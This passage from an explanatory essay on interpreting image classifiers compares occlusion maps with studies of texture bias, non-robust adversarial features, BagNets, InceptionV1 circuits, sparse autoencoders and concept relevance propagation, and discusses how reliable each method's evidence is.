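| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP, a transformer trained with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that modern training reduces this reliance. But the columns aren't directly comparable, because the alterations differed in strength. By the researchers' measures, smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. Shuffling also adds sharp edges between the pieces, which they acknowledge could themselves affect a network. Comparing networks within a column is safer,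 although modern training may include alterations that resemble the test.

The two studies also measure different things. A network could classify images by texture when texture and shape conflict, and still recognise most objects by shape when texture is weak. It would then behave like the earlier OR network, with one cue stronger than the other.

An occlusion map can't show whether a classifier uses a wheel's outline, texture or colour, because a grey square over the wheel removes all three. A texture that covers the whole object may hardly show on the map. If a network relies only on texture and 49 patches contribute equally to a logit of 10, covering one patch lowers the logit by only about 0.2.

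It would help to replace a region with a greyscale, smoothed or shuffled copy of itself, instead of painting it grey, and to make a separate map for each kind of copy. If a wheel were bright only on the map made with shuffled copies, that would suggest the classifier uses the wheel's local shape. The differences in strength that affect the study by Burgert and colleagues would affect these maps too.

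### Patterns that people cannot see

Networks can also use patterns too faint for people to notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function *f* that assigns a number to an image. With two classes labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if

E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] > 0,

which means that on average its sign agrees with the label. It is robust if it stays useful when an adversary makes the most damaging small change δ to each image:

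E[min over δ of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] > 0.

A useful feature that fails this second condition is non-robust. It helps classify ordinary images, but tiny changes to the pixels can reverse it.

To find out whether photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks wrong to people:

1. Take a picture, such as one of a dog, and choose another class, such as "cat".
2. Change the pixels very slightly until an ordinary network classifies the picture as a cat.
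3. Label the picture "cat", although a person still sees a dog.
4. Train a new network on these pictures alone, and test it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

In one version, they chose the new class at random for each picture. In the other, every class had a fixed substitute, so all dogs might become cats. The table gives the new networks' accuracy on ordinary test photographs.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
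|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with a random new class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with a fixed substitute class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most convincing. In that version, the visible features always point to the wrong class, so a network that learned only those features would get almost everything wrong. The new network was still right 43.7% of the time on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. It must have learned features from the faint changes that also work on real photographs.

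The second step of the procedure shows that the original network responds to these changes, and the fourth shows that at least some of them match patterns in ordinary images. Neither step measures how much the original network relies on faint patterns compared with visible ones. Some tiny changes may also fool a network without using any pattern in the data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one network's weights. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for such cases. They limit the account of how networks are fooled but don't undermine the accuracy figures.

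Covering a wheel removes any faint pattern in that area along with the visible wheel, so the occlusion score can't separate their effects. For the altered picture of a dog, an occlusion map for "cat" might be bright over the dog's muzzle. The map could be faithful, but most people would think it had failed. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations can't be both faithful and meaningful to people while networks rely on non-robust features. Adversarial training discourages networks from using these features, which may also help explain why it gave cleaner gradient maps in the BlockMNIST experiments.

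"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" also reports an experiment in which five network designs were trained on pictures altered to fool a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from those pictures were also fooled most often by alterations designed for the ResNet-50. Different networks therefore seem to learn some of the same faint patterns. The multi-view theory allows a view to be a pattern that people can't see. But it explains the benefit of ensembles by differences between networks, and these patterns seem to be partly shared.

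### Small patches whose evidence adds up

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested how far a network can get without combining distant parts of an image. Their BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 that look at small square patches separately. If *e*(*p*) is the evidence for a class in patch *p*, and there are *N* patches, the logit is

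*F*(*x*) = (1/*N*) · Σₚ *e*(*p*).

The arrangement of the patches has no effect, so five loose wheels could count as stronger evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a whole bicycle. The network in Allen-Zhu and Li's proofs computes its logits the same way, apart from the averaging.

A BagNet using patches 33 pixels wide had the correct class among its top five answers for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. With 17-pixel patches, it scored 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet. An ordinary ResNet-50 reaches about 93%. The patches that gave the most evidence for a class were often surprising. For the tench, a large fish, they showed fingers against a greenish background, because people in the photographs often hold the fish up.

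A BagNet's success shows that small patches contain enough information, but not that ordinary networks use them in the same way. Brendel and Bethge therefore tested whether evidence also adds up in ordinary networks. They divided each photograph into squares and chose every second square in every second row, about a quarter of the image. They replaced these squares with their average colour, first one at a time and then all together. If δᵢ is the change to square *i*, additive evidence means that

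*F*(*x*) − *F*(*x* + Σᵢ δᵢ) = Σᵢ [*F*(*x*) − *F*(*x* + δᵢ)].

The left side is the drop in output when all the squares are covered together, and the right side is the sum of their separate occlusion scores. The earlier wheels-and-windows example fails this test because covering both regions lowers the output by more than the sum of the separate drops.

For VGG-16, the two sides correlated closely when the squares were more than about 30 pixels wide, and so more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks showed stronger interactions. An occlusion map of VGG-16 should therefore lose less information about combinations of distant parts than a map of a deeper network.

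However, a high correlation doesn't prove that the evidence is additive. If the joint drop were always twice the sum of the separate drops, the correlation would be perfect, even though the separate drops would account for only half the effect. Also measuring the difference between the joint drop and the sum would reveal this.

Brendel and Bethge used BagNet heatmaps, which show exactly how much evidence each patch contributes, to predict which parts of a photograph matter to other networks. They covered the 100 squares of 8 by 8 pixels that a map ranked highest, about 13% of a standard image, and measured the probability that the network still gave the original class. A lower probability means that the map found areas that mattered more to the network.

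| Source of the map | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-169 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.369 | 0.528 | 0.602 | 0.589 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.250 | 0.492 | 0.580 | 0.515 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.326 | 0.545 | 0.614 | 0.571 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.162 | 0.379 | 0.479 | 0.423 |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 0.151 | 0.263 | 0.371 | 0.326 |

The BagNet's map did best for all four networks, although Brendel and Bethge made it without using any of them. This suggests that the networks rely on many of the same places. It also shows that a good deletion score proves little about one particular network, since the same map did well for all of them. The comparison didn't include occlusion maps, and it has the usual weakness of testing networks on images with covered pixels, which they haven't seen before.

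BagNets would make a good test for occlusion because the contribution of every patch is known. But an occlusion map would still blur those contributions. Covering a 29-pixel square changes every 33-pixel patch that overlaps it, and these patches together span up to 93 pixels, so the square's score mixes evidence from a much wider area.

### The car detector in InceptionV1

Features inside a network allow a closer comparison with the multi-view theory. The car detector described earlier, which Olah and colleagues found, is in mixed4c, a middle layer of InceptionV1. They read the weights that connect it to detectors in the previous layer. A positive weight at some position means that the earlier detector excites the car unit when it responds there. From these weights, they found that the unit responds to windows above wheels. *Zoom In An Introduction to Circuits*, a reader's summary of their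 essay, also lists a detector for the car's body.

Wheel and window detectors are the nearest known counterpart to Allen-Zhu and Li's views of a car. But a view has to be enough by itself, and positive weights don't show that it is. Suppose *w* and *n* are 1 when wheels and windows are present and 0 otherwise, and the car unit computes

*c* = max(0, *w* + *n* − *b*),

where *b* is a threshold learned in training. If *b* is 0.5, either part alone activates the unit, with an output of 0.5, and both together give 1.5. If *b* is 1.5, either part alone gives 0 and both together give 0.5. The weights are the same, but the unit behaves much like an OR in one case and an AND in the other. Only the OR version would treat wheels and windows as separate views.

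How much the wheel detectors affect the car logit is also uncertain, because the next layer mixes the car signal into its dog detectors. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suggest that it saves units and works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. The weights into one unit don't show what later layers do with its output, so measuring the wheel detectors' effect on the car logit would require switching them off and running the rest of the network.

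Olah and colleagues also propose that similar features form in different networks. They found curve detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a ResNet, but they call their evidence anecdotal, and it covers only simple features. The multi-view theory concerns more complex features, such as wheels and windows. If networks trained from different seeds all had equally influential wheel and window detectors, the seed wouldn't determine which of those views a network relies on. Finding curve detectors in every network doesn't show whether this is the case, because wheels, headlights and many other parts all contain curves.

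### Splitting a layer's activity into sparse features

Units that respond to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars, make a network hard to interpret one unit at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network meant to separate these responses. It represents a layer's activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once.

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, applied one to a CLIP vision transformer. For each image patch, let *x* be the list of numbers in the chosen layer. The autoencoder computes a much longer list *z* and then tries to rebuild *x* from it:

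*z* = max(0, *W*(*x* − *b*) + *c*),

*x̂* = *Dz* + *b*.

The tables of weights *W* and *D* and the lists *b* and *c* are learned. Training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ · Σᵢ *z*ᵢ.

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding *x*. The second penalises activity in *z*, which pushes most of its entries to zero. λ sets the balance between them. The autoencoder for CLIP had 24,576 features, 32 times the length of *x*. A person interprets a feature by looking at the image patches that activate it most.

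Stevens and colleagues then tested their interpretations by changing features. In a photograph that the classifier labelled "blue jay", they selected the bird's wing and found a feature that responded to blue feathers. When they suppressed it, the prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. In another test, a network labelled every part of a scene. Suppressing a "sand" feature across the whole image changed the labels of the sandy areas to "earth, ground" and "water" and left the other labels nearly unchanged.

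Suppressing the feature is a more specific test than covering the wing with a square, and it leaves the photograph itself unaltered.

The evidence is mostly selected examples. Stevens and colleagues don't report how often suppressing a feature produces the expected change, or how often suppressing an unrelated feature of similar strength would also change the predicted species. A person also chose the wing and named the feature, so the result could partly reflect a search for a convincing case.

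It helps to see exactly what suppression changes. Stevens and colleagues add back the part of *x* that the autoencoder failed to rebuild, so the altered activity is

*x*′ = *x* + *D*(*z*′ − *z*).

Changing only feature *i* from *z*ᵢ to zero subtracts *z*ᵢ times one column of *D* from the layer's activity. The resulting change in the prediction is good evidence that the network's output depends on that column's direction, but it doesn't show that the network treats blue feathers as a separate item.

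### Circuits through vision transformers

In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) connect such features across layers. They trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of three vision transformers and labelled 6,600 features by hand. Early layers mostly contained colours and lines, and later ones contained parts and whole objects. Sixteen people from outside the field found the features easier to interpret than ordinary units.

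To trace a prediction, they start from the class logit and work backwards. They select the features in the last layer that affect the logit most, then the features in the layer before that most affect those, and so on. If *u* is an earlier feature, *d* a later one and *m* the logit relative to the average of all classes, the importance of the connection is approximately

*I*(*u* → *d*) = (∂*m*/∂*d*) · (∂*d*/∂*u*) · (*u* − *u*₀),

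where *u*₀ is the feature's median activity over the dataset. The formula estimates how much the logit would change, by way of *d*, if *u* returned to its usual level. The selected features and connections form a circuit.

Kim and colleagues tested each circuit by setting every feature outside it to that feature's median. If *m* is 10 for the full network, 2 with every feature at its median and 9 with only the circuit left active, the circuit accounts for (9 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 87.5%, of the effect. They call this score faithfulness and average it over circuits of different sizes. The table gives the results for 1,500 ImageNet photographs.

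| Circuit | Standard ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ordinary units | 24.9% | 24.7% | 25.0% |
| Selected ordinary units | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Random sparse features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Selected sparse features | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

The selected features did far better than random ones, so the method finds parts of the network that matter. But the test is a masking experiment inside the network, with the median as the fill value. Setting hundreds of features to their medians may produce activity that the network never has on a real image. The circuits can also include the autoencoders' errors, which nobody has interpreted.

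In one of their circuits, for a photograph of a freight car, the "freight car" feature in a late layer drew on three earlier features, which responded to graffiti, containers and wheels. ImageNet's freight cars often have graffiti on them, so a network can learn to treat graffiti as evidence for the class. This would be hard to see in an occlusion map, because the graffiti is painted on the container and an occluding square covers both.

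Switching off the graffiti feature made the network less likely to confuse graffiti with freight cars. Kim and colleagues did this for seven classes with misleading features. They measured how well the class scores separated photographs of the real object from photographs showing only the misleading feature, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while ordinary accuracy barely changed (84.9% to 84.8%). They had identified each feature from a single photograph, so the improvement on other photographs is evidence of a learned feature, not a peculiarity of one image.

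Kim and colleagues average each feature over all patches to keep these circuits readable, so a circuit identifies the wheel feature but, unlike a heatmap, doesn't show where the wheel is. It also doesn't show whether graffiti, containers or wheels would be enough alone. Finding out would require switching off the three features in every combination, just as the earlier two-region example needed four runs.

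### One heatmap for each internal feature

Concept relevance propagation aims to show both where a feature is in an image and what it is. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, start from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network to the pixels. At a chosen layer, they let through only the relevance that belongs to one channel, which gives a separate heatmap for each channel. To work out what a channel detects, they collect the images in which it contributed most to a prediction, because the network may not use the channel in the images that activate it most.

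In a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a spotted woodpecker, the ordinary map was brightest on the head, around the black eye and a red stripe. The separate maps showed channels for red spots and black eyes on the head, and channels for dots on the body. The dotted texture was the most relevant feature for the prediction, but someone reading only the ordinary map would have guessed the eye or the stripe. The texture's relevance was probably spread over a larger area, so no single spot stood out.

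A single heatmap can also hide conflicting evidence at the same location. Achtibat and colleagues examined several channels that respond to buttons and keys. On a picture of a remote control, these channels were active in similar places, but those for round buttons supported "remote control" while one for keyboard layouts counted against it. For a laptop, the effects were nearly reversed. Adding these channels into one map cancels some of the evidence and removes the distinction between them.

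Their watermark example includes a more independent check. A map for the class "safe" highlighted a watermark running across the picture, and the most relevant channels responded to white strokes in written characters. Achtibat and colleagues switched off the 20 most relevant channels one after another, and the network could still recognise the safe. The watermark the map highlighted had therefore contributed to the prediction but was not essential to it. One of these channels also helped the network recognise whistles, mops and can openers in pictures with similar watermarks, and had legitimate uses in detecting a puma's whiskers and a spider's web.

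For any layer, the separate heatmaps for all channels add up to the original relevance map. They agree with it by construction, so they can't independently confirm it. If the propagation rules misrepresent the network, both kinds of map contain the error. Switching channels off and measuring the output directly avoids this problem.

People learned more from the separate maps. Achtibat and colleagues trained two classifiers, one of which learned to use a black border around the image. Participants saw explanations and judged whether the border affected the prediction.

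| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Concept relevance propagation | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

People who saw integrated gradients did no better on average than the 50% expected from guessing, yet they reported the highest confidence, about 77%. The participants knew which feature to look for, so the study doesn't show that the separate maps would help someone discover an unknown one.

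An internal feature can depend on parts of the image other than those where it is most active. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, applied attribution methods to sparse features in CLIP instead of to class scores. The patches that caused a feature to respond were often not the ones where it was most active, because attention mixes information across the image. One feature seemed to detect an open mouth but also needed the eyes and nose. A wheel feature could be active over a wheel and still depend on the bodywork above it. When they inserted patches into an image, those chosen by attribution restored the feature's activity better than those where it had been strongest.

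None of these studies measures how well an ordinary occlusion map agrees with the features inside the same network. One way to do so would be to combine the two experiments. Let *x*′ be the photograph with the wheel covered, and let *h* be the activity of the network's wheel detector. A researcher runs the original photograph but sets the detector to the value it has on *x*′, and calculates

*M* = *y*(*x*) − *y*(*x*; *h* := *h*(*x*′)).

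If covering the wheel lowers the car logit by 3 and *M* is 1.2, changing the detector alone reproduces 40% of the occlusion score. If *M* is near zero, the bright spot over the wheel comes from something other than this detector. The shares for several detectors needn't add up to 100%, because features can substitute for one another. Repeating the measurement over many photographs would quantify the agreement, which looking at the heatmaps cannot do.

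### Whether sparse features are the network's own

Such a measurement is only as reliable as the list of internal features it uses, and the lists that sparse autoencoders produce may be unreliable. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained several autoencoders on the same layer of a language model, changing only the random seed. In one case, with about 131,000 features, only 30% were shared between seeds. They suggest treating the features as a useful way to divide up the layer's activity rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

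Their autoencoders that penalise total activity, the type Stevens and colleagues used, were more stable than those that keep a fixed number of the strongest features, the type Kim and colleagues used. These results come from language models, so they may not hold for image networks. The mathematics is the same, though, so anyone who claims to have found a wheel feature should check that it reappears with another seed.

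An interpretable feature might not depend on what the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* found that some attribution methods gave similar maps for trained networks and networks with scrambled weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) made a similar comparison for sparse autoencoders trained on language models. Automated tests rated features from models with random weights about as interpretable as those from trained models. This may be because the input already has a sparse structure, which even a random network preserves. High ratings from people or programs are therefore weak evidence about what a network learned unless features from a random network score much lower. Changing a feature and measuring the output, as Stevens and colleagues and Kim and colleagues did, gives stronger evidence because it tests how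 the trained network uses the feature.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that if two features always occur together, an autoencoder trained only to reconstruct a network's activity can't reliably separate them without further assumptions. For example, if wheels and wheel arches always appeared together in the training images, the autoencoder might combine them, and a researcher would then see one feature where the network had two.

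These problems affect any attempt to test the multi-view theory with internal features. Suppose someone trains two classifiers from different seeds, fits one autoencoder to each and finds a wheel feature in only one of them. The classifiers may have learned different views, or the autoencoders may have divided similar activity differently. To find out which, the researcher would need to fit several autoencoders to each classifier and check whether the features differ more between classifiers than between autoencoders fitted to the same classifier.
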